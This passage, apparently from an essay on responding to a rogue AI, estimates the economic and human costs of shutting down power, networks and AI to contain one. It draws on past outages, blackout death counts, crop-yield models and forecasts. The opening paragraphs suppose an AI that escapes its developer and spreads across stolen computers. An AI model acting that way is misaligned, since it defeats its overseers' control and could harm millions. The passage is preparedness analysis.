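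Vermeer sets this case aside because he is asking what people could do once the AI is everywhere. The likelihood of that scenario depends on how small a capable AI can become. Self-improvement could reduce the hardware the AI needs, so responders should use the list of buildings as early as they can.

A rogue AI that spreads early may not have redesigned itself. The forum post *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* imagines an AI that flees its developer because, like Good's "selfish" machine, it considers building a successor too risky. Such an AI might be no more capable than a skilled person. It might still depend on large data centres, use the same internet services as everyone else and make mistakes that the people hunting it could exploit. Several assumptions that Vermeer finds unrealistic against a very capable AI would then be reasonable. They would become less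 reasonable if the AI later worked out how to pass on its goals and began to improve itself on stolen computers.

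## What recovery could cost the economy

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what it would cost the world economy to regain control of a rogue AI. The players in RAND's exercise wanted such a figure but didn't have one, and Vermeer doesn't give one for his last resorts. Stix and colleagues come closest, because they estimated the economic cost of twelve loss-of-control scenarios to place them on a chart.

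In one of these scenarios, people physically shut down a web of automated companies, and decades of economic dislocation follow. Stix and colleagues assume damage on the scale of the Great Depression, when world output fell by about 15 percent between 1929 and 1932. The same share of 2025 output is $16.7 trillion. They rightly call this figure extremely conservative, since it counts only one year's shortfall and the dislocation lasts for decades.

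In another scenario, an AI security system locks people out of American hospitals, banks and ports and resists removal. The estimated cost is $13.3 trillion, the midpoint of two figures that scale hurricane damage up to the whole United States. Hurricane Sandy gives $1.28 trillion, and Hurricane Maria, which did damage worth 87 percent of Puerto Rico's annual output, gives $25.4 trillion. The higher figure is a poor guide to the cost of a shutdown, because a shutdown doesn't destroy buildings as a hurricane does.

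Stix and colleagues also estimate the cost of three months of blackouts in the United States and the European Union, with 5 to 15 percent of electricity demand unmet. They value the missing electricity at $10,000 to $15,000 per megawatt-hour, which gives a total of $0.82 trillion to $3.69 trillion. Their paper mistakenly prints the lower figure as $0.82 billion. In their scenario the AI causes the blackouts, but a government could do similar harm by rationing power to cut off an AI's supply.

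All three estimates depend on a loose analogy or an assumed shortage. Real outages give better data, though all were far smaller than the shutdown in this scenario.

### Outages with measured losses

On 27 June 2017, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, malware aimed at Ukraine that spread to companies around the world. The shipping company Maersk needed about ten days to rebuild its network, according to its chairman. Auto Remarketing's *3 suggestions for handling cybercrime from 3 New York Fed economists* repeats the usual estimate of $10 billion in total damage. The Irregular Warfare Initiative added up the losses that victims had made public, including $300 million at Maersk and $1 billion at FedEx, and reached only $4.9 billion, so about half of the usual estimate has no published losses behind it.

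The $10 billion may also be too low, because much of the harm fell on companies that the malware did not infect. In *Pirates without Borders*, Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020) traced the losses from infected firms to their customers. They found that this spread amplified the initial drop in profits fourfold, and that customers with few alternative suppliers lost the most. According to MLex, an early version of the study put the customers' losses alone at $15 billion.

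On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1 percent of the total by Microsoft's count. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) puts the direct loss to America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. It estimates that airlines lost an average of $143 million each and manufacturers $6 million. Parametrix sells insurance against outages, so it has some interest in a high estimate, but its figure leaves out smaller companies, other countries and knock-on losses.

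Parametrix found that recovery took longest in industries that rely on physical computers, since staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Eradicating a rogue AI could require the same work on a much larger scale. If each technician can check and restore 20 computers a day, a million technicians would need 50 days to restore a billion computers.

On 28 April 2025, a blackout hit Portugal and all of mainland Spain, largely paralysing Spain for more than ten hours. The Spanish grid had lost 15 gigawatts of generation, about 60 percent of demand at the time, The Olive Press (2025) reported. The highest estimate of the cost to Spain is more than eleven times the lowest.

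| Who made the estimate | Loss to Spain | Share of one day's output |
|---|---|---|
| CaixaBank, a Spanish bank | Under €400 million | About 8% |
| Spanish government, upper limit | €800 million | About 18% |
| CEOE, an employers' association | €1.6 billion | About 36% |
| Bank analysts | €2.25 billion to €4.5 billion | 50% to 100% |

CaixaBank Research's *The economic impact of the blackout in detail* reports that Spanish household spending, measured mostly from card payments, fell by 34 percent on the day of the blackout. It then rose above normal for two days, which reduced the net loss to 15 percent of a normal Monday's spending. Household spending is about 55 percent of Spanish output, so the blackout cost about 8 percent of the day's output. The highest figure wrongly assumes that Spain produced nothing that day and never caught up.

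But CaixaBank assumed that exports, investment and public spending were unaffected, which is too optimistic. The employers' association, whose estimate appears in Ghana News Agency's *Business group says power outage in Spain caused €1.6bn in damages* (2025), said refineries could need a week or more to resume full operation. Deccan Herald's *Post-blackout in Spain and Portugal, companies count the cost* (2025) reports that the blackout also damaged some industrial ovens. The government's estimate of €800 million, reported in Catalan News' *Spain estimates blackout losses at up to €800m* (2025), lies between the bank's and the association's and may be the most sensible, although the economy minister called it preliminary.

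Unlike the losses above, Egypt's in 2011 came from a deliberate shutdown. The government cut off nearly all internet access for five days during mass protests. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, estimated the direct cost at $90 million or more. That was about $18 million a day, or 3 to 4 percent of the country's output during the shutdown. The estimate left out losses in online trade, tourism and call centres. Egypt also depended much less on the internet in 2011 than most countries do now, so the same measure would probably cost more today.

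### Why a month costs more than thirty single days

The Spanish government estimated that a day without power cost about 18 percent of a day's output. Thirty such days would cost 5.4 days' output, or about 1.5 percent of a year's. The true cost would probably be higher, partly because supplies would run down.

Suppose a factory keeps ten days' worth of parts and its supplier stops delivering. The factory loses two days of production in a 12-day interruption and 20 days in a 30-day one, so an interruption two and a half times as long causes ten times the loss.

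In 2026, for example, war in the Middle East cut oil supplies, and countries responded by drawing down reserves, finding other suppliers and using less oil. An International Monetary Fund official told Reuters that world growth would have fallen to 2.5 percent without these measures, compared with the IMF's forecast of 3.1 percent. The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* adds that the measures' effect was fading as the war dragged on. Countries had adapted successfully, but partly by drawing on reserves they could use only once.

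A company can also have goods to sell and customers who want them, yet no way to get paid. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, worked with researchers at Cambridge to model a cyberattack that disrupts a major payment system. The modelled losses to the world over five years average $3.5 trillion and range from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. Lloyd's puts the chance of the worst version at one in 1,000 years and expects the world economy to recover fully by the third year. The average loss is 350 times the usual estimate for NotPetya, the most damaging cyberattack so far. But past losses can't show that the model exaggerates, because nobody has yet disabled a payment system that the whole world uses.

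Companies still owe rent, wages and interest during an outage. A company that has $300,000 in cash and owes $10,000 a day can survive 30 days without income. A three-day outage costs it $30,000, but a five-week outage can bankrupt it, in which case it will not reopen when the power comes back. Its suppliers may then go unpaid, and some of them may fail too.

Most companies in that position would try to borrow. Crosignani and colleagues found that drawing on bank credit lines helped affected customers through the NotPetya shock, though the banks charged them more. Suppose a bank has promised credit of $1 million to each of 1,000 companies and can raise $100 million at short notice. It can help 20 companies after a cyberattack, but if 600 ask at once during a general shutdown, it has to turn most of them away, including many that would have recovered with a loan. Central banks could lend to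 the banks, as they did in 2020, but they would need working payment systems and some idea of which borrowers were still sound.

The evidence for this argument is weaker than its reasoning. Stix and colleagues cite studies finding that longer blackouts, heatwaves and recessions do more economic damage, but a longer event would do more damage even if every day cost the same. People also adapt. Shops that close on the first day of a blackout may open on the fifth with paper receipts and a borrowed generator. The cost per day could therefore fall for a while before the reserves and the cash run out.

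### A worked illustration

The following calculation is an illustration with assumed inputs, not a forecast. Suppose the shutdown reduces world output by a fraction *s* for *D* days. When the services return, output is still a fraction *g* below its normal path, and this gap closes in a straight line over *Y* years. The loss, as a share of one year's output, is

L = s × D/365 + ½ × g × Y

The half is there because the gap shrinks steadily to nothing, so on average it is half its starting size.

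Losing 20 percent of output for 30 days costs 1.6 percent of a year's output. A 10 percent gap that closes over two years costs another 10 percent. The total is 11.6 percent, and the slow recovery accounts for 86 percent of it.

In October 2025, the IMF projected that world output would be $123.6 trillion in 2026, according to Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*. In an economy of that size, the shutdown would cost about $2 trillion and the recovery about $12.4 trillion, for a total of about $14.4 trillion.

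| Case | Loss during shutdown | Gap afterwards | Cost of shutdown (share of a year's output) | Cost of recovery (share of a year's output) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main illustration | 20% for 30 days | 10%, closing over 2 years | 1.6% | 10% | $14.4 trillion |
| Shorter shutdown | 20% for 10 days | 10%, over 2 years | 0.5% | 10% | $13.0 trillion |
| Deeper shutdown | 50% for 30 days | 10%, over 2 years | 4.1% | 10% | $17.4 trillion |
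| Smaller gap | 20% for 30 days | 5%, over 2 years | 1.6% | 5% | $8.2 trillion |
| Slower recovery | 20% for 30 days | 10%, over 5 years | 1.6% | 25% | $32.9 trillion |
| Quick rebound | 20% for 30 days | 2%, over 6 months | 1.6% | 0.5% | $2.6 trillion |
| Long, deep shutdown | 50% for 90 days | 10%, over 2 years | 12.3% | 10% | $27.6 trillion |

With the main inputs, the recovery costs more than the shutdown if it takes longer than four months. Cutting the shutdown from 30 days to 10 saves only $1.4 trillion if the gap afterwards stays the same, but a shorter shutdown would bankrupt fewer companies and leave a smaller gap, so the saving would be larger. Only in the last two cases, where the economy rebounds as quickly as Spain's did or half of world output disappears for three months, does most of the cost come from the shutdown itself. However, a three-month shutdown would be very unlikely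 to leave a gap of only 10 percent.

The size of the gap and how fast it closes are the weakest inputs, because no measured outage lasted long enough to show either. Two years is roughly in line with Lloyd's model, in which the economy is back to normal by the third year. The evidence from wars is less encouraging, as the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) finds that output losses are large and persistent in countries where fighting takes place. But wars kill people and destroy factories, whereas a shutdown leaves most computers and machines intact.

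The $14.4 trillion estimate is close to the two larger figures from Stix and colleagues, the worst case in Lloyd's payments scenario, and the $13.6 trillion in *Lloyd's human pandemic scenario reveals potential global economic loss of $13.6trn* (2024). Slightly different inputs would have given $8 trillion or $33 trillion, so this agreement does not confirm the estimate.

The calculation is more useful for deciding what to prepare. If governments could cut the recovery time from two years to one, for instance by arranging emergency credit and clean backups in advance, they would save 5 percent of a year's output, or $6.2 trillion. Even if the chance of such a shutdown were only one in 1,000 each year, that would justify spending about $6 billion a year. The economist Charles Jones has studied how much to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe. Stanford GSB (2026) reports that the best amount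 averaged slightly more than 8 percent of GDP across 10 million simulations. That is far more than $6 billion, mainly because he includes the possibility that everyone dies. In about a third of his simulations, the best amount was zero, because the risk was negligible or the spending did no good.

### Would it be a depression?

In the main illustration, output over the first year is 8.7 percent below its normal path. That is about twice the loss in 2020, when, by the figures Jones cites, the pandemic cost the United States and many other economies nearly 4 percent of GDP. If the world economy would otherwise have grown by 3.4 percent, as the IMF forecasts for 2027, output falls by 5.6 percent from the year before.

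The main illustration is a terrible recession, but on annual figures it isn't quite a depression, if that means a 10 percent fall in output. It is also too short to be one, because output starts to recover after a month. World output fell by 15 percent over the three years from 1929 to 1932. If that decline was steady, the cumulative loss over those years was about 22 percent of a year's output, nearly double the 11.6 percent in the illustration, and the recovery had not yet begun. Output in the United States fell further, by more than a quarter by 1933.

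If output would normally have grown by 3.4 percent in a year, it has to average 13 percent below its normal path to fall by 10 percent instead. That would happen after the same 30-day shutdown if output then stayed about 12 percent below that path for the rest of the year.

A banking crisis could keep the gap open, as it did in the 1930s, and so could a second shutdown. If a dormant copy of the AI restarted six months after the first shutdown, people switched everything off for another 30 days, and the two-year recovery began again, the total loss would rise from 11.6 to 17.7 percent of a year's output, or about $22 trillion. Companies that had just borrowed to survive the first shutdown would be less likely to survive another, and investors might refuse to fund anything that a third shutdown would ruin.

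In 2020, governments limited the pandemic's economic damage by borrowing heavily and sending money to households and firms, and many employees could work from home. A network shutdown would cut off the internet that people need to work from home and the payment systems that governments need to send them money. Governments might also find it harder to borrow afterwards. In October 2026, the IMF was already urging countries to control their debts while borrowing costs were high, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

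On the other hand, a shutdown ends when people decide it is safe to switch things back on. Factories, roads and skills would still be there. If central banks and governments kept enough firms alive, the recovery could look more like Spain's in May 2025 than America's in 1933.

### The cost particular to AI

AI would probably be the last service to return. Officials might restore power and payments within weeks but still ban the kind of model that had escaped. Companies that depend on such models would then face a much longer interruption than other companies.

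More companies are using AI. In August 2026, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share of all American firms that use AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to census figures cited by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes banks that use machine learning to detect fraud and large companies that have built advanced models into their security and software development. It argues that a country cut off from these models loses productivity and cyberdefence at once. If this happened after a rogue AI incident, the country would lose that defence when it was needed.

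A hurried order to shut down AI systems might include banks' fraud detection, though a careful one would exempt it because most fraud detection uses much simpler models than a rogue AI would. If a bank that handles a million card payments a day had to switch off its fraud detection, 1,000 employees checking 200 payments each per day could review only a fifth of them. The bank would have to block the rest or accept more fraud.

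Investors have more at stake than most users. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for the year, up 77 percent, much of it for AI data centres. That is about 0.6 percent of world output. If all this spending stopped for a year, the direct loss would be roughly a third of the cost of the 30-day shutdown in the illustration. The 20 and 10 percent shortfalls would already include some of this loss, so adding all of it to the total would count that part twice.

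The indirect loss could be larger. A data-centre company that has borrowed $10 billion at 8 percent owes $800 million a year in interest whether or not its chips are running. It could probably survive a month without customers, but perhaps not a year-long ban. If it failed, its lenders would bear part of the loss.

The IMF has examined a milder shock, in which AI disappoints investors. In that scenario, American shares fall by 20 percent and world growth is 1.1 percent lower by 2028 than in the IMF's main forecast, according to Mint's *IMF raises India's growth forecast for FY27 and FY28*. If that means 1.1 percent less output, the loss would be about $1.4 trillion a year. A ban would presumably be worse, because AI that disappoints investors would still earn some money. Investors were already nervous when the IMF published this scenario on 13 October 2026. That day, a sell-off of AI-related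 shares pushed South Korea's main index down by 5.5 percent.

Shutting down AI would hurt some economies more than others. The IMF expected Taiwan's economy to grow by 10.7 percent in 2026, largely because it supplies the AI industry, and AI investment was helping to keep world growth above 3 percent. Countries that sell chips would suddenly lose their best customers. Many poorer countries would lose little from the absence of AI itself, but they would still suffer if the shutdown disrupted payments and shipping.

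### Could people go back to older methods?

People could probably replace most of what AI does. Nearly every company managed without AI agents in 2023, and many still have the staff and software they used then. In McKinsey's survey, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37 percent. Losing AI shouldn't ruin a company whose profits it hasn't changed. An order that stopped only the most advanced models could therefore cost most of the economy surprisingly little, at least in 2026, and the heaviest losses would fall on the AI industry and its investors.

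The argument is much weaker if people have to switch off networks or power as well, because the older software needs working computers and most companies have long since thrown away the paper forms that came before it. Losing the digital economy could also cost more than its share of GDP suggests, since that share measures what people pay for it, and they may pay very little for something they can't do without. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes a figure of about 10 percent of American GDP for the digital economy. By that measure, losing all of it for 30 days would cost 0.8 percent of a year's output. Electricity is only a few percent of most economies, yet household spending in Spain fell by a third on the day the power failed.

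Going back to working without AI also becomes more costly every year. Suppose AI does 10 percent of the work in an economy and people can take over 80 percent of that at short notice. Switching the AI off then costs 2 percent of output. If AI later does 40 percent of the work and people can take over only half, because experienced staff have left and nobody has maintained the old software, switching it off costs 20 percent. That is as much as the shutdown in the illustration, and the loss would last until people had relearned the work or trusted AI enough to switch it back on. Companies could slow this decline by maintaining older systems and practising with them, but they would have to pay for this every year, and competitors that didn't do it would have lower costs.

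## What the crisis and the recovery could cost in lives

In this scenario, some people would die because of what the AI does and others because of what people do to stop it. An AI could attack the power grid, release an engineered disease or provoke a war. A government that cuts off power and networks to contain the AI would also cut off home ventilators, water pumps and food deliveries. Nobody has seen an AI kill on a large scale, so estimates of how many people it would kill are mostly guesses. Blackouts have killed people many times, and researchers have a fair idea of how many died, who they were and what killed them.

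The two causes can also combine. A disease that infects a tenth of the world's 8.2 billion people and kills 1 percent of those infected would cause about 8 million deaths. If it killed 2 percent because hospitals had no power, another 8 million people would die. Under the convention used for economic losses, the second 8 million would count as deaths from the shutdown if the authorities ordered it, although none of them would have been ill without the AI.

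A disease could also cut off the power without any such order. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) lists an extreme pandemic among four ways the world could lose its electricity, because workers might be too afraid to go to work and maintain the grid. Deaths in a war are just as hard to attribute. An AI might deceive two governments into fighting, or one government might blame the other for the AI's attack, as players in RAND's exercise were inclined to do.

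### Counting deaths after a blackout

Official counts usually include only deaths that somebody has linked to the event. If a blackout stops the lift and a woman with a heart condition dies after climbing ten flights of stairs, her death certificate may list only the heart condition. Researchers therefore estimate excess deaths. They use data from earlier years to predict how many people would have died without the blackout, and subtract that from the number who did die.

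*Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimates how many more people died than expected during and just after the ten-hour power cut of April 2025. Konstantinoudis and Riou trained three statistical models on deaths from 2010 to 2024, allowing for temperature, public holidays and the COVID-19 pandemic, and used the most accurate one. On the day of the blackout and the two days after it, 167 more people died in Spain than the model predicted, while the official count of deaths from the blackout was seven. The 95 percent interval for the estimate is 28 to 300, so the true number is very uncertain. Portugal had no clear increase in deaths.

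Some of the 167 might have died within days anyway. Over the whole week, the estimate for Spain falls to 72, with an interval that includes zero. The blackout may mostly have brought forward the deaths of very frail people, or four more days of ordinary variation may simply have hidden the effect.

New York's blackout of August 2003 lasted up to two days, in hot weather. *Lights out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) compared deaths in the city with the number predicted by a model based on data from 1987 to 2005. It estimated about 90 excess deaths, with accidental deaths up 122 percent and deaths from disease up 25 percent. Because accidents normally cause only a small share of deaths, their larger percentage rise added fewer deaths. If total deaths rose by 28 percent, as *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* reports, disease must account for roughly 80 of the 90.

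The people who died would probably otherwise have lived more than a few days longer. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*, a study of Florida nursing homes after Hurricane Irma, reports that the risk of dying in New York stayed elevated throughout the month. In the Florida homes that lost power, deaths were about 25 percent higher over the first seven days and about 10 percent higher over 30 days. Although the percentage fell, the total number of extra deaths grew from nearly two days' worth of normal deaths to about three.

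The closest precedent for a deliberate shutdown is the Texas blackout of February 2021, when extreme cold pushed up demand for electricity and the grid's operators cut power to some customers to avoid losing the whole system. Roughly 12 million people lost power over five days, according to *Changing sensitivity to cold weather in Texas power demand*. The Texas Department of State Health Services (2021) eventually confirmed 246 deaths from the storm, counting only those that a medical certifier had verified.

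BuzzFeed News (2021) estimated 702 excess deaths in Texas in one week, with a range of 426 to 978. Its reporters fitted a trend and a seasonal pattern to weekly deaths from 2015 to 2019, and subtracted deaths from COVID-19. They also looked at neighbouring states, which had the same storm but less severe outages, to help separate the effect of the power cuts from that of the cold. The two effects can't be fully separated, because the cold was most dangerous to people who had no heating.

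Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in September 2017, and the government first reported 64 deaths. *Hurricane María and Public Health in Puerto Rico* explains that many doctors didn't know how to record a hurricane's role on a death certificate. The government later raised the toll to 2,975. A review cited in *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* estimated 3,000 to 3,500 excess deaths between September and early spring, after allowing for the many people who left the island.

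| Outage | Length | Excess deaths | Per million residents | Per million residents per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2025 | About 10 hours | 167 | 4 | 9 |
| New York City, 2003 | Up to 2 days | 90 | 11 | 6 |
| Texas, 2021 | Up to 5 days | 702 | 24 | 5 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017, first six weeks | 6 weeks | 961 | 290 | 7 |
| Puerto Rico, whole period | Over 200 days for most residents | 2,975 | 900 | 4 |

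The last two columns use rounded populations, and the six-week figure for Puerto Rico also comes from BuzzFeed News. The total death rate rises steeply with the length of the outage, but the daily rate stays between about four and nine per million. So these cases don't show that the daily toll climbs as an outage goes on, but they don't rule it out, because the storm itself killed some people in Puerto Rico, power came back gradually, and the island received outside help. In Texas, more than half the population kept its power, so the death rate among people who lost it was probably higher.

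At four to nine deaths per million people a day, a 30-day worldwide shutdown would kill about 1 million to 2.2 million people. This is a rough illustration, not a forecast. Billions of people live in places with weaker hospitals than Spain's, but many of them also depend less on electricity. The biggest problem with the calculation is that no other country would have power to spare, whereas after Maria, some dialysis centres shipped in generators and water filters from the American mainland, and thousands of residents moved there.

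### How the length of an outage changes who dies

In the first hours of a power outage, people die mainly from accidents and failed equipment. Some run generators indoors and breathe carbon monoxide, or start fires with candles. Such accidents caused four of the eight officially reported deaths in Spain and Portugal. Others die when their ventilators or oxygen machines at home lose power. In New York City, 7.6 percent of households include someone who uses electric medical equipment, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*.

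Over the next few days, cold, heat and delayed care become more important. Insurance Journal (2022) lists the causes of the 246 official deaths in Texas. Hypothermia killed 161 people, 125 of them aged 60 or older. Another 25 died when an existing illness worsened, for instance because they missed dialysis or oxygen treatment, and 22 died on dangerous roads. Carbon monoxide killed 19, fires ten, and falls and other injuries nine. BuzzFeed News found that deaths from cardiovascular disease also jumped that week, and many of those deaths may be missing from the official count.

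The weather therefore greatly affects the death toll. Konstantinoudis and Riou report that deaths rose by 2.4 percent over three days during Spain's blackout, which came in mild spring weather, but by about 11 percent over three days during a 2019 blackout in Tokyo that followed a typhoon. A government that shuts off one region's power might be able to wait for mild weather, but a worldwide shutdown would happen during winter in some countries whatever the date.

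After a few weeks, people begin to die of illnesses that doctors can normally manage. A month after Hurricane Maria, only nine of Puerto Rico's 68 hospitals had their power restored, according to *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure*. About half the residents had lost water and sanitation services. Dialysis centres appear to have lacked generator fuel, clean water and working telephones. Kidney patients usually need dialysis three times a week and can't wait long for it. About two-thirds of the deaths seem to have come after the first six weeks, based on a comparison of the 961 deaths in that period with later totals. The share is uncertain because BuzzFeed News did not adjust for people leaving the island.

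A planned shutdown could avoid many of these deaths. The authorities could leave hospitals and waterworks connected, deliver oxygen and generator fuel beforehand, and move the most vulnerable patients to places with power. They could also rotate the cuts so that no home went without heating for days. But there may be no time for this if the AI is spreading quickly, and the AI might use any building exempted from the shutdown. A hospital could do without an exemption if it had its own power supply and could run with its outside network connections unplugged.

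### Would 90 percent of Americans die?

People discussing long blackouts often cite a much larger number, that up to 90 percent of Americans would die within a year if an electromagnetic pulse destroyed the power grid. The number comes from a novel, though people usually attribute it to the EMP Commission, which Congress set up to study the threat.

At a House Armed Services Committee hearing on 10 July 2008, published as *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009), Representative Roscoe Bartlett described *One Second After*, a thriller by William Forstchen that he had read before publication. In the story, an enemy explodes a nuclear weapon high over Nebraska. A year later, 90 percent of Americans are dead and only 25,000 people are alive in New York City. Bartlett asked whether this was realistic, and William Graham, the chairman of the EMP commission, replied, "We think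 that is in the correct range."

Graham said the country had no experience of losing its infrastructure with a population of 300 million, most of whom could not provide their own food. He thought that about 30 million people could probably survive in a basically rural economy, as Americans once had. That is 10 percent of the population, so on his estimate the other 90 percent would die.

This argument treats a past population as the most the land could support without electricity. But the country's population doubled from 30 million in a few decades, still mostly without electric power. Graham (2017), in *Chairman's Report*, himself puts the population before electricity at just under 60 million. With that number, the same reasoning would leave 20 percent of the 2008 population alive instead of 10. The report reasonably adds that Americans today lack many of the skills and tools their ancestors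 had. That could make the toll higher than a comparison of populations suggests, but by an unknown amount.

Others connected with the subject have given different numbers. In testimony quoted by Power Magazine, former CIA director James Woolsey said the commission's 2008 report contained estimates that two-thirds or 90 percent of the population would die. According to The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die*, a commissioner named Wood spoke of "tens of millions, perhaps a great deal more", and then said that most Americans would die. Graham's 2017 report gives only "a large fraction". The wide range suggests that these estimates are judgements rather than the results of a model.

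The 90 percent claim depends on two assumptions, that a single nuclear explosion could black out the whole country for a year and that nearly everyone would die if it did. EPRI (2019) tested only the first. It found that even the fast and slow pulses together would not cause the national grid to fail, and that damage to large transformers would be minimal. It expected power to return about as quickly as after other large blackouts if utilities had already installed protection against the fast pulse.

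That condition is important, and there are others. The study covers a single explosion, according to the Edison Electric Institute's *EPRI EMP Report & Grid Security*, whereas Vermeer's plan for attacking an AI would need dozens over the United States alone. EPRI looked only at the transmission system, though Randy Horton, who worked on the study, told EPRI Journal that a pulse "would hit everything". EPRI was unsure how damaged relays or generator controls would behave, according to Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report*. More than 60 utilities helped fund the work, and they would have to pay much of the cost of any protection. The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force's *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019) warned that officials who relied on the study would leave the grid without effective protection.

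EPRI's findings are a good reason to doubt that one explosion would lead to the events in the novel, but they are much less reassuring about a rogue AI, which could try to black out the country by other means. Graham told the committee in 2008 that a widespread and well-coordinated cyberattack might be as catastrophic as a pulse. If an AI or a government kept the power off for a year, the lack of food would be as deadly as if a pulse had caused the blackout.

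Whether the equipment survives probably matters more than how the blackout begins. Graham pointed out that in 2003 the grid's protective devices disconnected power lines before they could be damaged, so engineers restored power within two days. Large transformers are often custom-built, and Moersdorf and colleagues report that a new one takes 12 to 24 months to make. An orderly shutdown leaves the transformers intact, so people can reverse it. An electromagnetic pulse, or an AI that wrecks the equipment, could cause a blackout that nobody can end quickly.

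### Growing food without electricity

At the 2008 hearing, Graham agreed with Bartlett that an average city has about three days' supply of food. The main danger in a short shutdown is therefore that lorries stop or shops can't take payment, even though farms and warehouses still have plenty of food. In a long shutdown, farms also produce less.

Moersdorf and colleagues estimated how much crop yields would fall if the whole world lost its electrical infrastructure. They used data on maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, which supply 57 percent of the calories people eat. They modelled how yields in small areas of land around the world depend on fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil. They then reduced the inputs to what would be available after the disaster and calculated the new yields.

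| Crop | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

The first year would be easier because farmers could use stored supplies. The world's above-ground diesel would run farm machinery for about a year if nobody used it for anything else. Fertiliser would be much scarcer, with about 12 percent of the normal amount of nitrogen left from earlier production. Electric irrigation pumps would stop at once. From the second year, Moersdorf and colleagues assume no fuel, factory-made fertiliser or pesticides. People would have slaughtered most livestock and kept cattle mainly to pull ploughs.

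Yields would fall the most in industrial farming regions. In North America and Oceania, they would fall by about 30 percent in the first year and 48 percent later, with losses of up to 75 percent in some places. The average loss in Africa would be about 26 percent, because farmers there use fewer machines and chemicals. But many African countries import food, and *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* reports that most countries would lose 25 to 50 percent of their food imports.

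These losses could be underestimates. Moersdorf and colleagues think their estimates are too low because they lacked the data to include improved crop varieties. Their model also compares farms that use many inputs with farms that use few, rather than measuring what happens when a farm loses its inputs. A farmer who has always ploughed with oxen has the animals and knows how to handle them, while one who suddenly loses a tractor may not. The model's prediction that rice yields would rise by more than 10 percent without pesticides is plainly doubtful. *Simulating Potential Yield If Industry Is Disabled* (Mörsdorf 2021), an earlier version, estimated somewhat smaller losses, of 10 to 30 percent at first and 34 to 43 percent later.

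A 48 percent loss of yield could starve fewer than 48 percent of people, because farmers now feed much of their maize and soybeans to animals, and people could eat those crops instead. Suppose people eat 55 of every 100 tonnes of a country's crops and the rest goes to animals and fuel. If the harvest falls by 45 percent, 55 tonnes remain, which is just enough if people eat all of it. They would have to change their diet quickly, waste almost nothing and move the food to where it was needed.

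On these figures, American farms could feed far more than a tenth of the population. That weakens Graham's argument about how many people the country could feed, but it doesn't refute his conclusion, because Moersdorf and colleagues assume that transport still works well enough to supply farmers and distribute food. If it didn't, people in cities could starve while grain rotted in the countryside. Many might die sooner from dirty water or untreated illness.

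A 30-day shutdown would do much less damage to farming. The spare nitrogen would cover about 44 days of normal use, so fertiliser factories could stop for a month without reducing the harvest much. Irrigation is more urgent because it supports about 40 percent of the world's food production, and a month without pumps in a dry growing season could ruin a crop. Governments could save many lives by exempting pumps from a shutdown, or by giving them manual controls and a separate fuel supply in advance.

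Preparation for other food disasters may be less useful. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers how people might eat if no crops grew but infrastructure was undamaged. Here, crops could still grow, but factories would have no power. Proposed emergency foods, such as protein that microbes make from natural gas, mostly need working industry. Moersdorf and colleagues therefore think people would mainly have to adapt traditional farming. Stocks of hand tools, seed and fertiliser would help, as would farmers who had practised using them.

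### Forecasts of deaths from AI

The *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) on Metaculus, a website where volunteers make predictions, defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10 percent of humanity within five years, or about 820 million people today. One question in the series is whether a catastrophe caused by AI, if it occurs, would reduce the population by 95 percent or more. The forecast was 57 percent when 230 people had made predictions and 30 percent when 309 had.

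Taken literally, the later figure implies a 70 percent chance, up from 43 percent, that more than one person in 20 would survive an AI catastrophe. That is some support for planning a recovery, but a "survivable" catastrophe here could kill anywhere from about 820 million to 7.8 billion people. The question leaves out all smaller disasters, including a shutdown that kills 2 million people and causes a depression.

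The forecast nearly halved while the number of forecasters grew by about a third, and no AI catastrophe happened in between for them to learn from. Forecasters may have changed their minds for good reasons, or people with different views may have joined. Forecasters usually improve by finding out when they were wrong, but this question is due to be settled in June 2101, and if 95 percent of people died, few would be left to check the answer. A forecast this unstable shouldn't count for much in deciding whether to cut the power.

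On Metaculus, 468 forecasters give a 25 percent chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurs, would be due to AI. Multiplying this by the two forecasts above gives a 14 or 7.5 percent chance that such a catastrophe would both come from AI and kill at least 95 percent of people. Carlsmith estimates a 40 percent chance that a failure causing a trillion dollars of damage would permanently disempower humanity. Humanity could permanently lose control without everyone dying, so his figure can't confirm or contradict either forecast.

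### When a shutdown saves lives

Suppose a worldwide shutdown kills 2 million people but is certain to stop a rogue AI that would otherwise kill 820 million. The shutdown saves lives on average if the chance that the threat is real exceeds 2/820, or about one in 400. If the AI would kill everyone, the threshold falls to about one in 4,000.

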